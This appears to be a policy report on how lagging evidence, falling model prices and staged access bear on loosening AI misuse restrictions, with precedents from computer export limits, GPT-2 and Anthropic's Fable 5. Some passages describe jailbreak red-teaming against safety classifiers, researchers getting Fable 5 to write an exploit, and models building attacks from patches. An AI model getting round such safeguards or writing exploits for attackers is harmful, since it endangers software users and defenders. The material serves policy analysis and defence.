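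Nobody can record a break-in until someone discovers it. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, found a median of 11 days between intrusion and discovery in the cases it investigated in 2024. The median was five days when the attackers announced themselves, as ransomware gangs do, and 26 days when an outsider had to tell the victim. IBM's 2025 survey of breached organisations found an average of 181 days. The figures differ partly because a few very long intrusions raise an average much more than a median, and partly because the two companies study different victims. A count of recent break-ins will therefore include most of those the attackers announced but few of those they hid.

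The delay for software flaws is deliberate, because finders normally withhold the details for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that disclosed flaws are therefore "a lagging indicator" of what AI models can do. On 8 July, three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that disclosures had spiked after the model. Anthropic's move to a 30-day limit for serious flaws in January 2027 will shorten the delay. It will also bring forward the disclosure of about two months' worth of unpatched flaws, which could look like a jump in discoveries early in the year.

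If a maintainer takes the full 90 days to release a patch and users then install it at the median pace in Verizon's data, 55 days, half of the affected systems are protected about five months after the discovery. At the same pace, if the patch comes early and the finder publishes the details 45 days later, more than half of the systems are still vulnerable at that point.

Attackers don't need to wait for details of a flaw, because the patch itself shows which code was wrong. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches, and it built working attacks from eight of them. From 21 patches to the core of Windows, it built eight attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each, from fixes that the developers had published but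 not yet shipped to users. Digital Today's account of Google's M-Trends 2026 report says that attackers used a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, 20 hours after its disclosure, and one in another program, Marimo, after 9 hours and 41 minutes. A regulator who collects data on patch coverage once a month would miss periods of exposure this short.

Attack tests take longer to build than to repeat. AISI took five months to build Zero Energy, and the attack phase of a European bank test lasts at least 12 weeks. But AISI had results for GLM-5.2 on its existing tests within about six weeks of the model's release in June 2026. A regulator who keeps a test network ready and up to date with patches can have much more recent evidence than one who commissions a new network for each decision.

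### How fast attackers' tools change

Whether ten-month-old evidence is out of date depends on how quickly attackers get better or cheaper tools. One measure is how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones, since a developer's restrictions stop mattering to most attackers once they can download an equivalent model.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts this gap at four to seven months. On 70 short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. On the simulated company network "The Last Ones", it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI has only a few such networks, so it treats the second comparison as weaker evidence. Through most of 2025 it had measured a gap of six to ten months. Other estimates are close:

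| Who measured it | What they compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, mid-2026 | Cyber tasks and simulated networks | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Combined cyber benchmarks | 6–7 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Length of cyber tasks completed | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, not only cyber | 4 months |

The Lyptus figure comes from The Decoder, and the general figure is Epoch AI's average since January 2026. When the FBI publishes an annual report, the average fraud in it took place longer ago than any of these gaps. So an ability that only closed models had at the time of the fraud can be available in a downloadable model before the FBI publishes its figure.

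A short average gap doesn't mean open models will match every closed model within half a year. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber ability. If open models keep following the trend six months behind, they would reach its level around 13 months after its announcement, in May 2027. AISI says its measurements can't predict whether they will. Harder tests also show wider gaps. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. When CAISI and AISI tested Kimi K3, a newer open model, on ExploitBench, it also trailed by a wide margin, although its safeguards did nothing to prevent the attempts, according to The Decoder. The four-month figure therefore probably understates the gap in exploit development.

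#### The falling price of a fixed capability

The other measure is the price per token of reaching a fixed benchmark score. Epoch AI tracked this price on six benchmarks and found that it fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the score. For GPT-4's score on PhD-level science questions, it fell 40-fold a year. Epoch doubted that the fastest falls, which were also the most recent, would last. *The Price of Progress* (2025), an MIT study, found that prices fell more slowly, by 5- to 10-fold a year.

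Attackers pay for finished work, however, and newer models often use many more tokens per task because they reason at length before answering. If the price per token falls 40-fold in a year but each task takes three times as many tokens, the price per task falls only about 13-fold. Epoch AI's September 2026 estimate for finished work is also about 13-fold a year. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) explains that this estimate follows the cheapest way to reach a given performance across models, reasoning settings and token budgets. The price per task therefore seems to fall more slowly than the price per token did, but the comparison is loose because the two Epoch estimates cover different periods and tests.

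Zhu tried to measure both prices with one set of data. The price per token at constant quality fell by about 40 percent a year between January 2025 and July 2026. The price per completed task could plausibly have risen or fallen, because Zhu had only one measurement of token counts, from the summer of 2026, and had to apply it to every earlier month. Zhu withdrew the per-task result reported in an earlier version of the paper. The 40 percent decline is far slower than Epoch's mainly because it covers the whole market, including expensive models. Epoch's rate better fits a criminal who can pick the cheapest adequate model.

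AISI's figures come closest to giving a price for a fixed cyber ability. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task and GLM-5.2, released four months later, cost $6.12. At that rate, the price would fall about 15-fold a year. In another comparison, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28, a 45-fold drop. These are advertised prices, and tasks that both models always solve are likely to be the easier ones.

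If the price falls by a factor of R each year, data that are *a* years old were collected when attackers paid R^a times today's price. If the price falls 50-fold a year, six-month-old data were collected when attackers paid √50, or about seven, times today's price.

| Evidence and its age | Price falls 40% a year | 13-fold a year | 50-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw published after 90 days (3 months) | 1.1 times | 1.9 times | 2.7 times |
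| Break-in noticed after 181 days (6 months) | 1.3 | 3.6 | 7.1 |
| Average loss in a new FBI report (10 months) | 1.5 | 8.5 | 26 |
| Average fraud in a new Crime Survey release (16 months) | 2.0 | 31 | 184 |

The right-hand columns overstate the change for any crime where the model is a small part of the cost. A fraudster still needs phone numbers, and accounts to receive the money.

The price also falls in steps. In Zhu's data, February and September 2025 account for half of the decline, because cheap and capable new models came out in those months. From January to July 2026 the index did not fall. Eight-month-old evidence could therefore still be a fair guide, while evidence from last month may be useless if somebody has just released a much cheaper model.

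### Why the latest months look better than they are

Delay also distorts comparisons between months. As with the figures on the British reimbursement rule, a count of frauds by date of payment will usually fall at the end of the series, even when fraud is rising.

Insurers face this problem because they must set aside money for past accidents that customers haven't claimed for yet. Their standard correction, the chain ladder, estimates the missing claims from how quickly earlier claims came in. Epidemiologists used similar methods on AIDS cases in the 1980s and call the estimate of the current figure a *nowcast*. The table uses invented numbers to show how many frauds a set of banks had counted at the end of each quarter.

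| Quarter of payment | By the end of that quarter | One quarter later | Two quarters later | Three quarters later | Estimated final count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 400 | 700 | 900 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| April–June | 400 | 700 | 900 | | 1,000 |
| July–September | 440 | 770 | | | 1,100 |
| October–December | 480 | | | | 1,200 |

At the end of December, the banks have counted 1,000, 900, 770 and 480 frauds for the year's four quarters. In the earlier quarters, the count grew by a factor of 1.75 in the first three months after the quarter ended, 1.29 in the next three and 1.11 in the three after that, or about 2.5 in total. The October–December count should therefore reach about 1,200, which means that fraud has risen by about a fifth over the year, although it appears to have halved in the counts so far.

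The correction relies on victims reporting at the same pace as before. If the banks add a button to their apps that makes reporting easier, 60 percent of victims might report within the quarter instead of 40 percent. The 480 reports would then represent 800 frauds, and the chain ladder would show a rise when fraud had fallen. If better voice clones mean that victims take longer to realise they were defrauded, and only 30 percent report within the quarter, the 480 reports would represent 1,600 frauds. Changes in AI tools or reporting rules can easily alter the pace, and both kinds of change are likely around the time of a threshold review.

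It also misses reports that arrive after the period the table covers, which here is three quarters. Some investment scams run for years before the victim notices. Insurers learned about such delays from asbestos, which made people ill decades after they breathed the dust. The insurance market Lloyd's of London lost roughly £8 billion between 1988 and 1992, partly on claims like these.

Multiplying the number of reports to correct for delay doesn't work when events are so rare that there are no reports. If nobody has reported an AI-assisted attack on a power station this quarter, multiplying by 2.5 still gives zero. Insurers handle this with the Bornhuetter–Ferguson method, which adds the claims reported so far to the share of expected claims that should not have arrived yet. Suppose analysts expected four such attacks a quarter and normally hear of 40 percent of them within it. After a quarter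 with no reports, the estimate is 0 + 4 × 0.6, or 2.4 attacks. This estimate depends almost entirely on the number expected, so two sides in a dispute about a threshold could each get an estimate that reflects their own starting assumption.

None of these methods adds the victims who never report.

### Indicators that move earlier

Losses and recorded break-ins are lagging indicators. A leading indicator changes before harm occurs, which gives a regulator time to act, but it is usually weaker evidence that harm will follow.

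**Criminal forums** react quickly. In June 2026, the month GLM-5.2 came out, hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily they could get around its refusals, a consultant at GuidePoint Security told Axios. These discussions are evidence of interest, but not that anyone has carried out an attack.

Prices that buyers actually pay are harder to fake than talk. In September 2019 Zerodium, which bought exploits, raised its top price for an Android exploit to $2.5 million, above the $2 million it paid for an iPhone exploit. Its founder said Android was getting harder to attack and iPhone exploits were flooding the market. Regulators could track what criminals charge for access to a company's network or for a bank account that can receive stolen money. A rising price suggests defenders are making such access and accounts scarcer, but it could also mean more criminals want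 them, so analysts also need to know how many are sold.

Data on blocked attempts are available almost at once, because a bank's software logs them as they happen. A rise in blocked cloned-voice calls while losses stayed flat would show that the defence was under more pressure, which the loss total alone would not reveal. It might also warn other banks, since callers whom one bank turns away are likely to try others.

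**Test results** can come earliest, because a developer can let testers use a model before release, but they still go out of date. In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models can complete was doubling every eight months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. Lyptus Research has since estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months, or 4.3-fold growth a year. Its researchers suspect that the true growth is faster still, because the length of tasks the best model could complete rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when they let it use ten million tokens instead of two million.

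Analysts should call an indicator leading only if they can show that it changed before losses did in the past, and by roughly how long. AI-enabled crime is too recent to provide many cases to check. Until there are more, a burst of forum activity is a good reason to investigate, but a lack of activity is weak evidence that losses won't rise.

### When evidence is too old for the decision

Old evidence can still support a decision if the harm could not have grown past the tolerance in the meantime. Let H be the yearly harm that the evidence implies under public access, T the tolerance, and G the factor by which attempts grow in a year. If the chance of success and the loss per success stay the same, the harm after *t* years is H × G^t. It reaches the tolerance when

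**t = ln(T / H) / ln(G)**

The total delay has to be shorter than this. It consists of the age of the data when the regulator receives them, the time taken to decide, and the time the developer would need to restore the restriction if the decision proved wrong. The last part counts because harm keeps growing until somebody can stop it.

| Tolerance divided by current harm | Attempts double each year | Attempts quadruple | Attempts grow 13-fold |
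|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| 4 | 24 | 12 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 40 | 20 | 11 |

The last column assumes that attackers keep their total spending on models constant while the price falls 13-fold. That is pessimistic for most crimes, because attackers also run short of people and time. If defences are improving, G should be the growth in harm after accounting for those improvements.

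If a harm is $3 million a year, the tolerance is $12 million a year, and attempts quadruple each year, the harm would reach the tolerance in 12 months. When an FBI-style annual report comes out, the losses in it are ten months old on average. If the decision then takes two months and restoring the limits takes one, the total delay is 13 months, so the evidence is too old. Monthly figures from banks, corrected for late reports and two months old, would cut the delay to five months. That would still be too slow if the harm were already $6 million a year and attempts grew 13-fold each year, because the harm would reach the tolerance in about three months.

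The formula assumes smooth growth. If attempts jump when somebody releases a cheap new model, harm can pass the tolerance long before the formula predicts. A regulator would therefore also need to plan a review for each major release.

It is strictest for open-weight models, because their developers can't withdraw them, so the total delay never ends. As long as the number of attempts keeps growing, no figures are recent enough, however quickly the regulator collects them. Someone who wants to publish the weights would have to show that harm will level off below the tolerance.

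## How restrictions have been loosened so far, and on what evidence

High-performance computers help states design nuclear weapons, plan battles and break codes, so the US government requires a licence to export the most powerful ones to countries such as China and Russia. Between 1993 and January 2002, presidents raised the performance threshold for this requirement seven times. These increases are a close precedent for raising an AI capability threshold, because computing power kept getting cheaper and Congress eventually made the president justify each change in writing.

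### Export limits on high-performance computers

Officials rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The dates and limits below come from McLoughlin and Fergusson's 2006 report for Congress, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*. The limits from 1996 onward apply to civilian buyers in China, Russia and similar countries.

| When the president announced or applied the limit | Licence required above (MTOPS) |
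|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

US presidents usually argued that buyers could get similar computers from foreign suppliers, so export limits only hurt American manufacturers. The argument had some merit. New desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) in 2004, so the 1996 limit would by then have covered many office PCs.

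A 1997 act required the president to report to Congress on each increase in the limit for computer exports. The report had to cover how far foreign countries could supply computers between the old and new limits, every military use of such computers, and the effect of those uses on national security. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviewed these reports. Most of its reviews are titled *Export Controls*, so they are easiest to tell apart by date.

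The 1996 increase came before the act and relied heavily on a Stanford University study. In 1998, GAO's *Export Controls* found that the study lacked evidence for its conclusion that the computers were too widespread to control. GAO's *Export Controls* testimony from the same year added that subsidiaries of American companies dominated the overseas market, and that American manufacturers reported losing no sales to foreign rivals in countries such as China. After the act took effect, GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) found that the president's report on the July 1999 increase did not fully meet the legal requirements, and GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) concluded that the January 2001 increase was not adequately justified.

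The January 2002 increase in the export limit began with a letter from a computer industry group. The president reported that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors, which come close to 190,000 MTOPS, would be widely available in early 2002, and named ten makers. For *Export Controls* (2002), GAO contacted all ten. By May only one, Unisys, was producing such a server. Some of the others planned theirs for 2003 or later, and some had no plans to make one. Commerce Department officials had not studied foreign availability themselves because, they said, industry had made its case informally. The old limit also placed little burden on exporters, since companies applied for only 16 licences at or above it in 2001 and Commerce approved 15.

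The president's report said much less about the danger. It claimed that the computers would be of little value to countries without the knowledge to use them, which is an argument that the danger was overestimated. But it didn't discuss China and Russia, which had that knowledge. Machines at or below the new limit could meet 98 percent of the US military's computing needs. Defense officials told GAO that the limit had been determined by the market and by what they thought they could still control.

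The State Department had a better argument, which the president's report left out: anyone could link uncontrolled computers into a cluster. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) had already reported that people were building clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from ordinary parts when the limit was 28,000, and had called the controls ineffective for that reason. But clusters are hard to run without the software that comes with a finished machine, and a Defense Department analysis in October 2001 concluded that a cluster does not match a single high-performance computer. Clusters could therefore reach the same raw operations per second, but it was doubtful that a weapons designer could do as much with them. Similarly, an open-weight AI model may match a closed one on a benchmark but take more skill to use in an attack.

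The 1997 act didn't require evidence about defences. A later act required yearly assessments of how exported technology had helped countries of concern and what countermeasures the United States might need, but the Defense Department had not completed these by 2002. GAO had also recommended in 2000 that the department determine which countermeasures were necessary. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) reports that it still had not done so.

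Nobody could check afterwards whether the increases had done harm. In January 2002 US inspectors still had to make about 700 visits to exported computers in China, and the Chinese government decided when they could go. Russia had already evaded the licence rules to install 16 IBM computers at a nuclear weapons site, and it moved them to a commercial centre only after two years of negotiation.

In February 2006 the president adopted a new measure of computer performance and a new limit. Under that limit, 28 of the 29 computers that Commerce had licensed with extensive conditions since 2002 would no longer need a licence. Officials could not document how they had chosen the limit. The Defense Department said that analysing every military use was impractical. That may well be true, but the president's report did not tell Congress so or say that the administration had asked for a change in the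 law. GAO found fault with each of these justifications, but the increases still took effect because the act required a report and set no consequence for a bad one.

### GPT-2 and the absence of known misuse

OpenAI made a similar decision in 2019 without any law to guide it. That February it announced GPT-2, which could continue a piece of writing in fluent English. The company feared people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others online and write spam in bulk, so at first it published only a small version, with about a twelfth of the full model's 1.5 billion parameters. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model on 5 November.

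When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019, it reported that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had also built a detector that recognised about 95 percent of the model's text, which it considered too inaccurate to rely on alone. The detector was the only evidence about defences. The lack of misuse suggested that the danger had been overestimated. Copies made by others supported the argument that withholding the model would achieve little because similar models were already available. In August, two graduate students at Brown University had published a model of the same size that they had trained to imitate GPT-2.

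Outsiders had had a model of that size for only about 75 days without a known campaign. By the rule of three, that record can't rule out a rate of about 15 campaigns a year, even if OpenAI would have noticed every one. If it would have noticed one in twenty, that rises to about 290 a year. The company's monitoring found people discussing misuse on public forums, but a government propaganda team would be unlikely to discuss its tools there.

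An experiment that autumn suggests that misuse was unlikely to be noticed. Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used a version of GPT-2 to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme and submitted them to a federal website, where they made up more than half of all comments received. Weiss reported the test himself and withdrew the comments. OpenAI's decision to release the last version may still have been right, because withholding it protected few people once the Brown students had made their copy. But the lack of recorded misuse added little support for the decision.

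### Dropping persuasion from the tracked risks

OpenAI's first safety framework, published in December 2023, tracked persuasion, meaning a model's ability to change people's beliefs or get them to act. The company dropped the category in April 2025. Under the new framework, OpenAI tracks a risk if it is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and "instantaneous or irremediable", according to *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning with its products, and investigations of influence operations.

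This decision comes closest to resting on the claim that the danger was overestimated. OpenAI argued that persuasion was the wrong kind of harm for a framework meant for sudden or irreversible disasters. It didn't claim that people had become harder to persuade or that rivals' models were just as persuasive. Coggins and colleagues note that OpenAI had rated its o1 model "Medium" for persuasion and released it. Extra safeguards began at "High", so the limit had not restricted any released model when OpenAI removed it.

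The criteria matter for voice cloning because fraud causes many small losses that a bank can sometimes repay. The expected yearly harm could be far above what a government would tolerate even if no single loss were severe or irremediable. Coggins and colleagues compared the framework with a list of 24 categories of AI risk and found that it allows OpenAI to evaluate its models for fraud and manipulation but doesn't require it to. After dropping a category, the company also no longer commits to measuring that ability in each new model, so it may not collect the evidence that would justify restoring the category.

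### The release of a Mythos-class model

When Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026, it said that wider access would depend on safeguards. In May, it wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of such models, and it promised a general release once it had developed those safeguards. Anthropic tied release to controls on the model, not to how many flaws maintainers had patched.

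On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which it described as a Mythos-class model made safe for general use. Separate AI systems called classifiers check each request. If they detect one about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or copying the model's abilities, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. This happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Anthropic offered the same model without the cyber safeguards, as Mythos 5, only to Glasswing partners. By then there were roughly 200 partners, up from about 50, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*.

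The release therefore rested on access safeguards. Anthropic did not cite better defences, and most of the flaws it had reported to maintainers were still unpatched. It also did not argue that the capability was harmless or already common. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that, in Anthropic's tests, Mythos needed 31 minutes to write an exploit for a known flaw in the core of Windows. Anthropic kept the ability to write exploits restricted and offered the rest of the model separately, so strictly speaking it did not raise a threshold.

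Attack tests are the right evidence for such a claim, but these tests targeted the classifier. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful requests, and found none. The UK's AISI made progress towards one in a brief test. When a test finds none, the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit at about three for the same amount of effort, so users who spend 10,000 hours trying after release could still find as many as 30. Anthropic says that preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible and that it aims to make them slow and difficult enough to develop that it can catch them before anyone uses them widely.

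#### The June export controls

Three days after the release, the US government put export controls on both models. Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code that exploited one of them. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the settlement a fragile truce.

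The main public account of the evidence is Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It argues that the capability was available in other models, since Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases, and promised the government earlier access to future models for testing. CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong.

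The comparison with weaker models is persuasive about this one incident, but it doesn't show that other jailbreaks would be as harmless, since a technique that works for an easy task might also work for a hard one. Anthropic is drafting a system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to distinguish these cases. It would score a jailbreak by how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it unlocks, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find.

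#### Fewer false positives or a higher threshold

Anthropic loosened the limits twice more that summer. In August, it announced an update that cut biology questions passed to the weaker model by about 85 percent (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Anthropic said the update reduced false positives, which are harmless requests that the classifier stops. The Next Web described it as loosening the guardrails (*‘Access versus catastrophe’*).

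An 85 percent drop in blocked questions can mean that a classifier has become more accurate or that the company has made it less sensitive. Suppose the classifier used to block 10,000 biology questions a day, ten of them dangerous, and now blocks 1,500. If the 1,500 include all ten dangerous questions, the classifier has become more accurate and no more dangerous questions get through than before. If the company simply made it less sensitive, several dangerous questions may now get through. To tell which happened, an outside tester would need to run the old and new classifiers on the same set of dangerous requests and compare how many each one catches.

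In September Anthropic released Fable 5.1, which users can ask to find software flaws but not to write exploits for them. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that its newest cyber safeguards produce 60 percent fewer false positives, partly because of this change. Some of the improvement therefore comes from no longer counting requests to find flaws as harmful, which raised the threshold for blocking them. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports the change as about 60 percent fewer cyber interventions per session for some users.

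Letting a model find vulnerabilities while blocking it from writing exploits favours defenders. But an attacker could find a flaw with Fable 5.1 and write the exploit with another model, such as the open-weight GLM-5.3, which has built working attacks on Firefox. Evidence that defences had improved would have helped, such as a test showing that maintainers had already patched most of the flaws Fable 5.1 can find. Decision-makers did not include such a test in their published case for any of these loosenings, from the computers of the 1990s to Fable 5.1.

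### What staged access can detect

Developers often loosen a restriction in stages and treat the absence of observed harm at each stage as evidence for moving to the next. OpenAI released progressively larger versions of GPT-2, Anthropic gave selected customers access to Mythos first, and Fable 5.1 allows one task while still restricting another. A stage provides useful evidence only if the harm could occur during it and somebody would notice.

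Suppose the police normally record 100 cloned-voice frauds a month, and a developer then gives more people access to a voice model. The monthly count varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about ten. An analyst who accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm should react only to a count of 118 or more. The true rate would have to rise to about 127 a month for the count to have an 80 percent chance of reaching 118. The table gives the same calculation for other counts.

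| Usual number of recorded cases in the period | True rise needed for an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8% |
| 100 | 27% |
| 10 | about 90% |
| 1 | more than fivefold |

These figures assume that the count varies only by chance. Real counts also vary with reporting habits and press coverage, so the rise would usually have to be larger.

A stage also gives only part of the public access to the model. If full release would double the number of frauds from 100 to 200, and the stage reaches a tenth of the people who would misuse the model, the count rises by only ten. The analyst has about a one in four chance of reacting to that increase. To detect the problem reliably, the stage would have to include more than a quarter of the eventual fraudsters, which is too many for a small trial. Catastrophic attacks normally number zero, so a stage can reveal a disaster only after it happens.

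The developer can detect much smaller effects by watching its own accounts, because it doesn't have to pick out new cases from a national total. In June Anthropic began to keep all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days for this purpose. It relaxed the rule for Fable 5.1, which eligible customers can use with no retention until Anthropic finishes a new system that stores the data on infrastructure the customer controls. Logs like these record suspicious requests, but not whether somebody later lost money.

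#### Why vetted users differ from attackers

Early users are seldom like the people the restriction is meant to stop. Glasswing's partners maintain important software or run banks, and they would lose a great deal by attacking anyone. OpenAI gives unrestricted access to its cyber models only to vetted researchers, companies and government partners. The absence of attacks while access is limited to vetted users is therefore little evidence about what attackers would do, but this stage can show how much the model helps defenders, how often it causes accidents, and whether outsiders gain access to partners' accounts.

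A developer could remove this selection effect by lifting a limit for a random 5 percent of its ordinary accounts and comparing their misuse with that of the rest. But serious attackers may be too rare for the trial to include any. If one account in 100,000 belongs to a serious attacker, a service with a million accounts has ten of them. A 5 percent trial would have about a 60 percent chance of including none of the ten, while full release would reach them all. Developers can avoid this problem by paying skilled people to imitate attackers, as Anthropic did in its search for jailbreaks, provided the testers are as patient and well funded as real attackers.

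### The rules for changing a threshold

| Rule | Who decides | Reasons the rule provides for |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework of April 2025 | OpenAI's leadership | A rival has released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards |
| Anthropic's policy | Anthropic | The company's own assessment of risk, which it publishes in risk reports |
| Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 | The company's own governance body | A safety case, a structured written argument that a release is safe enough |
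| EU AI Act | The European Commission, unless the European Parliament or the Council objects | Technical progress has left the threshold out of date |
| California's SB 53 | The state legislature, after yearly advice from the Department of Technology | Developments in technology, research and standards |

OpenAI's clause covers the case where a rival releases a model at the "High" or "Critical" level without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then reduce its own safeguards if it has rigorously confirmed that this happened, judges that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announces the change publicly, keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support that last claim. These conditions are strict as written, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them, and Coggins and colleagues point out that its chief executive can reject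 the recommendations of its safety advisers. The clause doesn't require defences to have improved, because it is based on the capability being available elsewhere.

Anthropic's policy of May 2025 had a similar clause, under which the company would also have made the case to the US government for regulation. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards fell short. It now explains its reasoning in risk reports, one of which evaluates Fable 5's safeguards. Under Google DeepMind's framework, a model that reaches a critical level of ability can go on general release only after the company's governance body finds the safety case adequate. DeepMind could use evidence about patching or fraud in its safety case, because its cyber threshold refers to expected harm.

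Companies can also loosen restrictions by rewriting their safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. It found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification, and that several companies judge their risk relative to competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry. All twelve scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk they would accept. Unless a company states that limit, outsiders have no baseline for measuring changes to it.

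The two laws use computing power to decide which developers have duties. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can raise or lower this threshold when algorithms or hardware improve, so that it reflects the state of the art. Cheaper hardware is a reason to raise it, because more models cross it, but better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because smaller training runs become more dangerous. A developer whose model crosses the threshold can also argue that the model poses no systemic risk, but it has to support the argument, and the Commission can reject it.

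SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. Each year, starting by 1 January 2027, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to update these definitions, but only the legislature can change them. A large developer that materially changes its safety framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but the law sets no standard for how good those reasons must be. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though what counts as a violation is unclear.

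## Who has to prove the case, and how to combine the evidence

Under the EU AI Act, a developer that disputes its model's classification has to support its argument, so it loses if its evidence is weak. Most of the other rules specify who decides but not which side loses when the evidence is unclear. This matters because evidence about defences is usually unclear.

### Burden and standard

Whoever carries the burden of proof must supply the evidence, and loses the argument if it falls short. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be. In a criminal trial, the prosecution carries the burden and must meet a high standard. In most civil cases, the claimant carries the burden but only has to show that the claim is more likely true than not.

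Suppose analysts estimate that ending a restriction would cause between $2 million and $20 million of harm a year, and the tolerance is $10 million. If the company that wants to end the restriction has to show that harm will stay below $10 million, it fails, because the range reaches $20 million. If the government that wants to keep the restriction has to show that harm will exceed $10 million, it also fails, because the range starts at $2 million. With the same evidence, the restriction stays if the company has the burden of proof and ends if the government has it.

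The standard can come from the cost of each mistake. Let q be the probability that the defences are adequate, L the loss from ending a restriction when they aren't, and R the loss from keeping it when they are. Ending the restriction is the better bet if

**q > L / (L + R)**

In a hypothetical example, a restriction costs legitimate users $10 million a month and the next review is a year away, so wrongly keeping it costs $120 million. Wrongly ending it causes $40 million of net harm a month. If the developer hosts the model and can restore the limits after three months, the loss from wrongly ending the restriction, L, is also $120 million, so a probability just above 50 percent that the defences are adequate is enough to end it. If the developer publishes the weights and the harm lasts five years, L is $2.4 billion and the probability has to exceed 95 percent. The same evidence about defences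 could therefore justify a hosted release but not a downloadable one.

### Making the party that loosens prove safety

People who put the burden of proof on developers usually start with the information developers hold. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) points out that developers know more about their systems, and know it earlier, and that some of this knowledge is hard to pass on even when the law requires it. There are also few developers, so the duty would cover few companies. Supporters also argue that some harms can't be undone, so wrongly judging a defence adequate would do much more harm than wrongly judging it inadequate.

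*Affirmative safety* (2024) argues that a regulator should ask for positive evidence that risks are below an acceptable level, and should not settle for a lack of clear evidence of danger. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that governments set the risk tolerance and developers show that they meet it. It suggests that this would encourage developers to release models in phases.

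Developers know much more about their models than about the defences against them. Anthropic knows what Mythos Preview can find, but it doesn't know how many routers run the repaired version of wolfSSL. The developer of a voice model can't see how many suspicious calls a bank blocked. A developer that had to prove the whole case would need data it can't obtain. It would make more sense for the developer to prove what the model can do and how well its access controls work, and for banks, software operators and public agencies to be required to share what they know about defences. If one of them refuses, the regulator can assume that the missing figure is unfavourable to whoever withheld it.

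The people who lose most from a restriction may also be unable to argue against it. In Commey's baseline, sophisticated adversaries have a 61 percent chance of finding a substitute for a restricted model within a year, while ordinary defenders, such as a small hospital's security staff, have a 50 percent chance. Those staff can't prepare a technical case for release. Commey proposes that the review estimate how soon each group would find a substitute and how much release would add for each, and count the users whom public access would newly enable. These estimates would give anyone arguing for release specific claims to prove.

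### Making the party that restricts justify itself

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that governments that restrict AI should bear the burden of proof. They describe three features that make an intervention "extraordinary": it acts on harms that are expected but not yet demonstrated, it limits companies that make a tool when other people commit the harm, and it bypasses the ordinary legislative process, for example through an emergency order. The more of these features an intervention has, the stronger its justification needs to be.

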